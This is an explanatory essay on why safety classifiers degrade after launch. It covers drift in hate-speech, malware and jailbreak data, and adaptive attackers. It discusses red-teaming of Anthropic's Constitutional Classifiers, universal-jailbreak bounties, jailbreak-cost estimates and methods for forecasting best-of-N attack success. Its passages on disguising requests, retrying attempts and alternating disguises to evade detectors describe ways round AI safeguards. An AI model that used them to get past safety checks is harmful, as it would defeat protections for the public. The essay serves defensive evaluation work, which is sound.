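A classifier's error can rise after launch even if nobody is trying to get around it, because the world changes and new inputs stop resembling the training data. Researchers call this drift. A learning curve doesn't account for when the examples were collected, so even a perfect fit can mispredict next year's error.

### Three things that can change

The inputs can change while the rules stay the same. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a faked video of a journalist in a jacuzzi led to a wave of hateful messages in 2020. A classifier trained before then is unlikely to have learned to connect jacuzzis with abuse.

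The share of harmful inputs can also change, for example when a news story draws abusive users to a usually calm forum. In the earlier example of a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, about half the flags are correct when one input in 1,000 is harmful. If the share rises to one in 100, about 91% of flags are correct, although neither error rate has changed.

What counts as harmful can change too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) mentions "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult, and terms for Asian communities that became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs once used against them. As a result, some training examples labeled five years ago may now have the wrong label, as well as being unrepresentative.

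These changes often happen together and are hard to separate, but the remedies differ. If only the share of harmful inputs has changed, a new threshold may be enough. The team needs to label new examples when new topics appear and relabel old ones when meanings change.

### Why a shuffled test set hides drift

Suppose 20% of each month's posts are about events that began that month, and a classifier gets 5% of posts wrong when its training data covered the event and 25% wrong when the data didn't. If the team shuffles a year of posts before splitting them into training and test sets, the training set will include posts about every event, and the measured error will be 5%. If the team trains on January to November and tests on December, the error will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%, which is the better forecast for next January.

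Jin and colleagues made this comparison on five datasets. For the split by date, they trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%, keeping the share of abusive posts the same. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa on the English datasets and for versions of BERT, a similar language model, on the others.

| Dataset | Time span | F1, random split | F1, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
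| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English tweets, abuse in general | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

The 17-point drop in the first row doesn't seem to come from a harder test set. A language model given instructions but no training examples scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later one. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful words change over time, reports that studies consistently find sharp drops on data far from the training period. The Chinese dataset is an exception. Jin and colleagues suggest this may be because it covers only sexism and so has fewer topics.

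A cleaner comparison uses the same test items for both splits. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, tests on comments from the last eight months of its data. One training set overlaps with those months and the other ends before them, so any difference in results must come from the training data.

Splitting by date doesn't help if the harmful and harmless examples come from different periods. *TESSERACT* (2024), a paper on malware detection, warns that a classifier may then learn to tell the periods apart. If a team combined attack prompts from 2023 with harmless prompts from 2026, the classifier could identify the harmless ones by the names of current AI models.

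### A jailbreak detector over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of drift in attacks on chatbots. A jailbreak is text that gets a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Its dataset has about 3,900 prompts containing jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters to detect attacks, using the first month of data. The detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A team that measured the detector's learning curve in the first month would have concluded that it had almost no room to improve.

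They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts labelled by the current detector, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period, while the retrained one caught 99.7%, the same as a detector retrained every week with human labels.

This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each detector to label the next week's prompts almost perfectly. The benefit shrank or disappeared when there was less data to start from or more time between updates. The next table shows the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

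| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Fixed detector | Own labels | Human labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The results also depended on the type of classifier. When Piet and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model, a design similar to a linear probe, self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining. The self-labelled classifier caught 95.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 96.4% without retraining and 99.9% with human labels. Teams that use probes may therefore still need to pay for labels.

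The timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the attacks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten attacks, choosing templates either by popularity or by how fast they were gaining votes, and added a different harmful request to each. Real attackers may have used quite a different mix. With so few templates, many later attacks reuse wording from earlier weeks, which probably makes self-labelling look easier than it would be in practice.

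Piet and colleagues also assumed that correct labels never change and that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the results don't cover deliberate evasion. Their dataset included only human-written attacks that fit in a single message and work with many different requests. The retrained detector caught only 9% and 12% of two kinds of machine-generated attack that weren't in the dataset. A separate monitor caught 40% and 59% by testing whether the suspicious text also made a language model answer other harmful requests. The monitor was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, but it could find new kinds of attack for people to label.

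### Hate speech and malware over longer periods

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. GPT-4o received only instructions, and its general training data ran to October 2023, so the fall can't be due to an ageing training set.

Most of the drop in GPT-4o's F1 probably came from a fall in the share of hateful posts. One small model in the study never flagged a hateful post in any year. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The smaller hateful share alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63. An evaluation of posts from a particular year should therefore report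 the false negative and false positive rates separately.

The study also tested the hate-speech models that Vidgen and colleagues had trained on text annotators wrote to trick them. The extra training improved the later models' results on HateCheck but did not prepare them for ordinary changes in language. On the Reddit posts, their average scores across the hateful and harmless classes were between 0.55 and 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the first model.

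Malware detectors have been tested over a longer period. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from the first two years. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Test period | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.5 |
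| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 59.5 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 47.2 |

A shuffled test set from 2013 and 2014 would not have revealed this decline, and neither would complaints about false alarms, because the false positive rate fell slightly. Some of the decline occurred because malware authors change their code to avoid detection.

The decline was also uneven. Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again in 2024. On an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, the same method missed 22% of malware at first, 48% a year later and 45% after that. A straight line through the first two or three years would have been a poor forecast in both cases.

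### The floor that drift creates

If old examples go out of date, a team could train only on recent ones, but then it would have fewer. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, models trained on a single year did worse overall than models trained on all years combined. The study suggests that a single year provided too little data.

A simple model shows how to balance age against quantity. Suppose a team trains on its n most recent examples, and that reaching further back adds a penalty of δ per example. With an exponent of one half, as in the running example, the error on current inputs is

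e(n) = a + b·n^(−1/2) + δ·n

To find the best n, set the derivative to zero:

−(b/2)·n^(−3/2) + δ = 0

This gives n* = (b/2δ)^(2/3). With b = 2 and δ = 0.000001, b/2δ is one million and n* is 10,000. At that size, the limited number of examples adds 2 percentage points to the floor, a, and their age adds 1, so the error is 3 points above a however many older examples the team has.

| Most recent examples used | Error without drift | Error with drift |
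|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 4,000 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 40,000 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 15.6% |

A team with 4,000 examples would barely notice the drift, but training on 40,000 would produce a worse classifier than training on 10,000. At 300 labels a week, collecting 40,000 examples would take two and a half years, so the earliest would be quite old by the end.

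Substituting n* into the formula gives an extra error of 3·(b/2)^(2/3)·δ^(1/3). Because δ is the penalty per example, it halves if the team collects labels twice as fast. The extra error depends on the cube root of δ, so it falls only from 3 points to 2.4. Halving the extra error would take eight times as many labels per week.

Whether the team can see drift in the learning curve depends on how it draws its anchors. If it trains on the most recent 1,000, 4,000 and 40,000 examples and tests on new ones, the error will fall and then rise. If it draws every anchor at random from the whole archive, the samples all have the same average age, so the drift penalty is about the same at each anchor and the curve looks like an ordinary power law with a higher floor. If the test set is also a random sample of the archive, the penalty doesn't appear.

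The real penalty can't keep growing forever, and the malware results show that it may come in jumps, so it won't follow a straight line. A team can also give old examples less weight instead of dropping them, which may work better than any cut-off.

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove in *Time and the Value of Data* that, for a standard way of estimating a probability distribution, an unlimited supply of outdated data can be worth only a limited amount of current data. In their experiment on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. The language of abuse may well change faster than the language of Reddit posts in general.

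### Theorems on learning under drift

The cube root in the simple model also appears in published theorems. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarize the standard result. Training on the r most recent examples gives a statistical error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of order rΔ. Here Δ is the most that the distribution can change between one example and the next. The VC dimension ν measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The best window gives a total of order

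(νΔ)^(1/3)

This is the error above that of the best classifier in the family. The result matches the simple model if b grows with √ν and δ grows with Δ. It requires independent examples, a limit on the drift at each step and a finite VC dimension. Long proved the upper bound in 1998, and no method can improve on its order in the worst case.

The error can be much lower under stricter conditions. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a case where the input distribution stays fixed and only the labelling rule changes. Every label is correct, and the family of classifiers always contains the current rule. The error is then of order √(dΔ), where d is again the VC dimension. If Δ is one in a million, its square root is 0.1% and its cube root is 1%, ignoring the other factors. For some families, including linear classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee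 an error of a lower order.

Safety labels contain mistakes, so the cube root is probably the better guide. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for learning linear classifiers when the rate of wrong labels is limited. The drift term in its error bound is again of order Δ^(1/3).

A team can't use these theorems to predict its own classifier's error, because they leave out constant factors and the VC dimension of a large neural network is so big that the limits on error exceed 100%. The theorems do support the trade-off between old and recent data if drift is gradual.

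A team rarely knows Δ in advance, and Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need it. The algorithm starts with a few recent examples and repeatedly doubles the window. It stops when some classifier's error on the larger window differs from its error on the smaller one by more than chance would explain. Checking every possible classifier isn't practical with a large network, but a team can do something similar by training on its latest 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples and comparing the results on its newest labels.

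### Adding time to the forecast

To forecast error at a future date, a team needs to know how it depends on both the number of examples and their age. It can keep the newest month for testing and measure one learning curve on data that end just before that month, another on data that end three months earlier, and a third on data that end six months earlier. A simple formula for all three is

e(n, k) = a + b·n^(−α) + g·k

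where k is the number of months since the training data ended and g is the error added per month. Suppose the error with 4,000 examples is 8.2% on new data, 9.1% after three months and 10.0% after six. Then g is 0.3 points a month. In the running example, a classifier trained on 16,000 examples would start at 6.6% and reach 8.4% after six months, slightly worse than the smaller one was at the start.

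This formula assumes that drift reduces accuracy by the same amount at every training-set size, which the team can check using the three curves. A single test month may also be unusual, so the team should repeat the measurement with earlier months as the test set.

The team may also want to know how much its old labels are worth. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) measures this as the amount of current data that gives the same loss, divided by the amount of old data. If 4,000 examples from last year do only as well on today's inputs as 2,000 new ones, they have lost half their value. Valavi and colleagues found that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value, so the ratio can depend on dataset size.

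The monthly decay g also gives a retraining interval. If the team retrains every R months, the classifier's average extra error is g·R/2. Let C be the cost of retraining, N the number of inputs a month and v the cost of each error. The total monthly cost of retraining and drift is C/R + N·v·g·R/2, which is lowest when

R = √(2C / (N·v·g))

With 100,000 inputs a month, a cost of $1 per error, $2,400 per retraining and g = 0.003, the best retraining interval is four months. If the labels take two months to collect and check, each new version is two months out of date at launch, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the error rate whatever the interval.

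*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible version of this idea. The method fits a simple regression to predict a model's error from when the model was trained, when it will be used and how much the data have shifted. It then compares the likely costs of retraining and waiting, allowing for uncertainty in the forecast. It had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the flight-delay dataset. Its advantage was negligible on a dataset of fake reviews, the closest of the seven to a safety task.

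Retraining whenever an alarm goes off is often no more efficient than retraining on a schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings. For models that stay fixed between updates, a regular schedule beat alarms by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data when drift was sudden or gradual. Alarms did better only when the data alternated between two states. Random noise set off some alarms and used up the allowed retrainings before the drift began, while other alarms missed gradual drift. The study used a simple linear classifier and assumed that correct labels arrive immediately, which rarely happens in safety work.

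A team without labels can still monitor the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores with a fixed reference set and detected about 87% of artificial shifts, typically after about 40 inputs. The shifted data were mostly harmful and the reference data harmless, so an alarm could simply mean that the share of harmful inputs had risen, and it doesn't measure lost accuracy. False alarms were more than five times as common on varied traffic unless Leong reset the threshold. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a similar alarm to prompt a team to investigate or recalibrate when the stream of attacks changes.

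Neither kind of alarm can detect a change in what counts as harmful if the inputs stay the same, because the classifier still gives the same text the same score. To detect such a change, people have to label a fresh sample under the current rules, even in months when no alarm goes off.

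## When attackers adapt to the classifier

An adaptive attacker changes their inputs because of what the classifier catches, which undermines a learning-curve forecast in a different way from drift. The argument has three premises:

1. A learning curve gives a classifier's average error on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution.
2. An adaptive attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution, but looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
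3. If the attacker finds one, the attack succeeds, however rare such inputs are in the distribution.

A low average error doesn't limit how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. Let p(x) be the frequency of the harmful input x, and let m(x) be 1 if the classifier misses x and 0 if it doesn't. The false negative rate is Σ p(x)·m(x). An attacker who can pick any x succeeds at the rate max m(x), which is 1 unless the classifier misses nothing. Cutting the false negative rate from 5% to 0.05% leaves that maximum at 1.

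Experiments have also found classifiers that are accurate on ordinary inputs but easy to attack. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of many sizes as classifiers and then attacked them with automated methods. Their smallest model judged at least 86% of film reviews correctly, but one attack turned almost all of its correct answers into wrong ones. On spam, all the models were at least 98% accurate before any attack, but their resistance varied a lot, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

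### How much harder more data makes the search

The obvious reply is that finding the classifier's mistakes takes work. A long-tailed example shows how the work grows with the data. Suppose harmful requests come in types, and the kth most common type makes up 0.61/k² of them (the 0.61 makes the shares add up to one). The most common type accounts for 61% of harmful requests and the tenth for 0.6%. As in Novikov's model of learning curves, the classifier catches every request of a type that appeared in its training data and misses all the others. After n harmful training examples, the expected share of requests that belong to unseen types is

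Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ ≈ ½·√(0.61π/n) ≈ 0.69/√n

This share is the false negative rate on ordinary traffic, and it follows a power law with no floor. The table compares it with two attackers' chances of success. One attacker draws types at random, in proportion to how common they are, and the other happens to know the 5,000th most common type.

| Harmful training examples | Types seen | Unseen share | Average tries at random | Chance that type 5,000 gets through |
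|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 2.2% | 46 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% | 145 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 437 | 0.22% | 460 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.07% | 1,450 | 97.6% |

A hundred times as much data makes the random search ten times as long but makes almost no difference to the second attacker, who needs only one try in nearly every case. The team would need about 28 million harmful examples to have an even chance of including type 5,000.

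Making attackers search longer can still justify the cost of more training data. Suppose a service closes an account after ten flagged requests, and a new account costs an attacker $20. With 10,000 training examples, a random searcher has a 6.7% chance of getting through before each account is closed, and will spend about $300 on accounts on average. With a million examples, the chance falls to 0.7% and the average cost rises to about $2,900. That would deter many people who are only curious.

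But anyone who finds an unseen type can post it online, and every reader then needs only one try. Once the team notices, it can add the type to its training data. This stops the copies but barely changes the unseen share, because so many other types remain unseen.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real classifiers also catch some unseen types that resemble those they have seen. If this one caught 90% of unseen types, the random search would take ten times as long. But an attacker with some knowledge of the classifier would choose from the other 10%.

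### Attackers who weigh the cost

In the example, attackers spend effort searching but can use any type without effort. Disguising a request may also take effort. Strategic classification is the study of people who put effort into changing their inputs to get a better decision.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set this up as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). A player called Contestant starts with an input x and may change it to y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximizes

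f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 when a rejected input becomes accepted, so it changes a rejected input only if it can reach some accepted input for a penalty of less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that the decision on the changed input matches the correct label of the original. This scoring rule suits safety work because disguising a harmful request doesn't make it harmless.

Suppose a safety classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. Harmless requests score at most 40, and undisguised harmful ones are spread evenly between 60 and 100, so the classifier makes no errors on ordinary data. A disguise costs an attacker $1 for each point it takes off the score, and getting through is worth $20. Attackers whose requests would score below 70 will pay for a disguise, so a quarter of harmful requests will get through. If the team lowers the threshold to 40, even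 an attacker who starts at 60 would have to spend the full $20, so no attacker gains from a disguise, and the classifier still flags no harmless requests. A learning curve can't show that the lower threshold is better, because both thresholds have zero error on ordinary data.

The best defence is harder to find when costs are more complicated. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient learning method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score when costs are "separable", meaning c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, as they are in the example. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best score is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

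They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the cost of changing a message to roughly reflect the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing a link to malware is expensive, for instance, because the link is the point of the message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite wrong.

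That result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that a classifier tuned to one assumed cost can lose much of its accuracy if the true cost differs at all. In the example, if getting through is worth $30 instead of $20, a quarter of harmful requests get past the lower threshold too. The paper proposes training against a range of possible costs, but someone trying to build a weapon may value success far more than any cost in that range.

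More data may not solve the problem, even in principle. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a family of classifiers can be learnable from a fixed distribution but stop being learnable when people respond strategically, even if the costs of changing their inputs are very simple. It doesn't show that any particular safety classifier has this problem.

Attackers on chatbots do get worse answers when they use some disguises. Anthropic measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which random guessing gets 25%. The model got 74% right normally, but 49% with one kind of disguise and 32% with another. Both kinds had got past earlier classifiers. An attacker using the second kind would therefore get much worse help. The researchers found the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find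 other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Contestant sees Jury's rule before moving, but Hardt and colleagues argue that hiding the rule isn't a robust defence, because details may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A chatbot reveals one of its classifier's decisions to the user when it blocks a request.

### Retraining on data that the classifier has changed

A team can collect the new attacks and retrain, but attackers will then respond to the new classifier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this loop. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's "performative risk" is its average loss on the data it brings about:

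PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

An ordinary learning curve holds the distribution fixed, so it leaves out this dependence on θ. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. A team that has reached a stable model gains nothing by retraining, although another model might have lower performative risk.

In their simplest example, a coin's odds depend on the prediction. A feature X is +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. With μ and ε both 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, because predictions further from ½ make this coin more predictable. Retraining never reaches that point, because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the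 new θ will change the odds.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one minimum) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Attackers can easily break the last condition. Suppose they have two disguises, and a classifier can catch only one at a time without flagging too many harmless requests. The team trains on last month's attacks, which all used the first disguise, so attackers switch to the second. When the team retrains on the second, they switch back. Each new classifier's learning curve rises to a perfect score on the latest data, but the classifier misses every attack after launch.

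The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Attackers who learn from each other violate this assumption, because a classifier that stopped them in January may not stop them in June. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction also differs from strategic classification in that it makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model and leaves out people's goals and the effort they spend adapting.

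More recent theory gives some grounds for hope. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably regularized retraining converges even when the model strongly influences the data, if the data contain a "stable signal" that this influence doesn't remove. The malware link in a spam message may be such a signal. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent may be the dangerous information itself, which an attacker needs in a usable form however they disguise the request. Nobody has shown that real attacks meet the theorem's conditions.

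### Red-teaming the Constitutional Classifiers

About 440 (4.4%) of the 10,000 synthetic attacks on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers still worked, and an attacker who knew which ones worked would use only those. A single successful attack may get an answer to only one question, so Anthropic also paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions in detail.

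Anthropic ran two such tests. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The second test was a public demo in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one.

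One universal jailbreak in 300,000 interactions would be a very low error rate on ordinary traffic, but against attackers who needed only one, the system lasted less than a week. The demo was harder to defend than a real service because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers or investigate suspicious users while the demo ran.

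In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, and compared four designs by how often red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found a "high-risk vulnerability". A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
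|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a linear probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final design went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Discovery rates decrease down the table, but the counts are small. If the final design had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but one person may make thousands of them to refine a single idea. The questions and rewards also changed between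 tests.

The result depends on who tests the classifier. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The study also gives a little evidence that extrapolating one classifier's learning curve can underestimate how accurate a combined system can become. Anthropic trained its linear probe on about a quarter of the available examples, because more examples didn't improve it. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a small separate classifier still let through substantially fewer recorded jailbreaks than either did alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

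### Later tests

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, states that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but warns that attackers can probably develop new strategies. A test like this can only show how much effort has failed so far.

Independent testers have started to report how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But for biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

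In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,000 figure covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a better attack might cost less, and even $14,000 is a small sum for a well-funded group.

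These results support the reply that finding gaps takes effort, and they show that the effort needed can rise quickly, but they don't show that the gaps disappear. Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It wasn't universal, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "narrow". Even so, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it prompted US export controls. The new classifier's recall on this one technique is over 99%, but that figure is little help in estimating how many other bypasses remain.

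### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A team may be able to forecast how an adaptive attacker's success grows with effort, and average error is the wrong quantity to forecast for such an attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a method for failures too rare to appear in a test. A request that doesn't produce the unwanted behaviour the first time might produce it if someone sent it a million times. The paper therefore estimates each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a model's answer to it shows the behaviour, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

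Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n, the negative logarithm of Q follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−s)

The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests might show no failures, but an attacker who found the riskiest of 100,000 requests could expect it to work after about 60 tries.

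Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the single riskiest request were that close. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1.7% would count as close if the truth were anywhere from 0.17% to 17%. A forecast that is too low can make a dangerous system look safe. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

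The longest forecasts in the study covered about a thousandfold increase in requests. The method is for a language model's answers, but a team could try adapting it to a classifier's scores. The team would take the ten harmful test requests with the lowest scores and use them to estimate how many more requests it would take for one to score below the threshold.

### Forecasting success after many attempts

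An attacker may instead keep retrying the same harmful question with small variations. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of questions on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They assume that each question has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of questions that still hold out is then approximately

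1 − S(N) = C·N^(−α)

Here S(N) is the success rate after N attempts, and C depends on α and β. The attacker's failure rate again follows a power law, with a floor of zero. When α is small, a few questions are very hard to break and the success rate rises slowly towards 100%.

The most accurate version of the method starts from a measured success rate. If attacks have succeeded on 80% of questions after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast share of questions still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.2 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 8%, which gives a success rate of about 92%.

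Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful questions, with every combination of three attack methods, two language models and two automatic judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. The simpler method assumes that each question's observed success rate is its true rate, so it predicts that a question with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. But if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will.

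The formula can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one combination, the team forecast that 466 attempts would break 95% of the questions, and the true number was 484. In two other cases, the forecasts were 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 320 and 223.

The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against one model, a method that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks threats by their success on a single attempt may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

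The zero floor may be wrong for a system with a good classifier. The Beta distribution gives every question some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100%. If, for some questions, the classifier blocks every version the attack can produce, the true curve will level off below 100%. A team could fit a version with a nonzero floor, but the floor would be as hard to estimate here as it is on a learning curve.

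### When attacker and defender both spend more

The first two methods hold the defence fixed. Howe and colleagues also measured the effect of strengthening it through adversarial training, in which a team attacks its own classifier, adds the successful attacks to the training data and retrains. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary data usually stayed the same or improved, so an ordinary learning curve would have shown little of this gain.

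They then calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, given how much the defender has used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below one for every model size, so when the defender's computing power doubled, the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. Similarly, in the unseen-types example, doubling the data makes the random search only 41% longer.

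The study counts the attacker's computing power for each attacked input, while the defender trains the classifier only once, so this doesn't mean that attackers use less computing power overall. An attacker could use far more than the defender if every input needs a new attack, or far less if one attack can be reused.

Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same level of protection, though more computing power in total. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computing power than defending them. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

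### One family of attacks at a time

All these forecasts assume that future attacks will come from the same source as the measured ones. Jones and colleagues draw their test requests and future requests from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt. Feng and colleagues fit α and β to one set of questions, one attack method, one model and one judge, and warn that the forecast may change if the questions change. Howe and colleagues let the attacker put more resources into a method but not invent a new one during the forecast.

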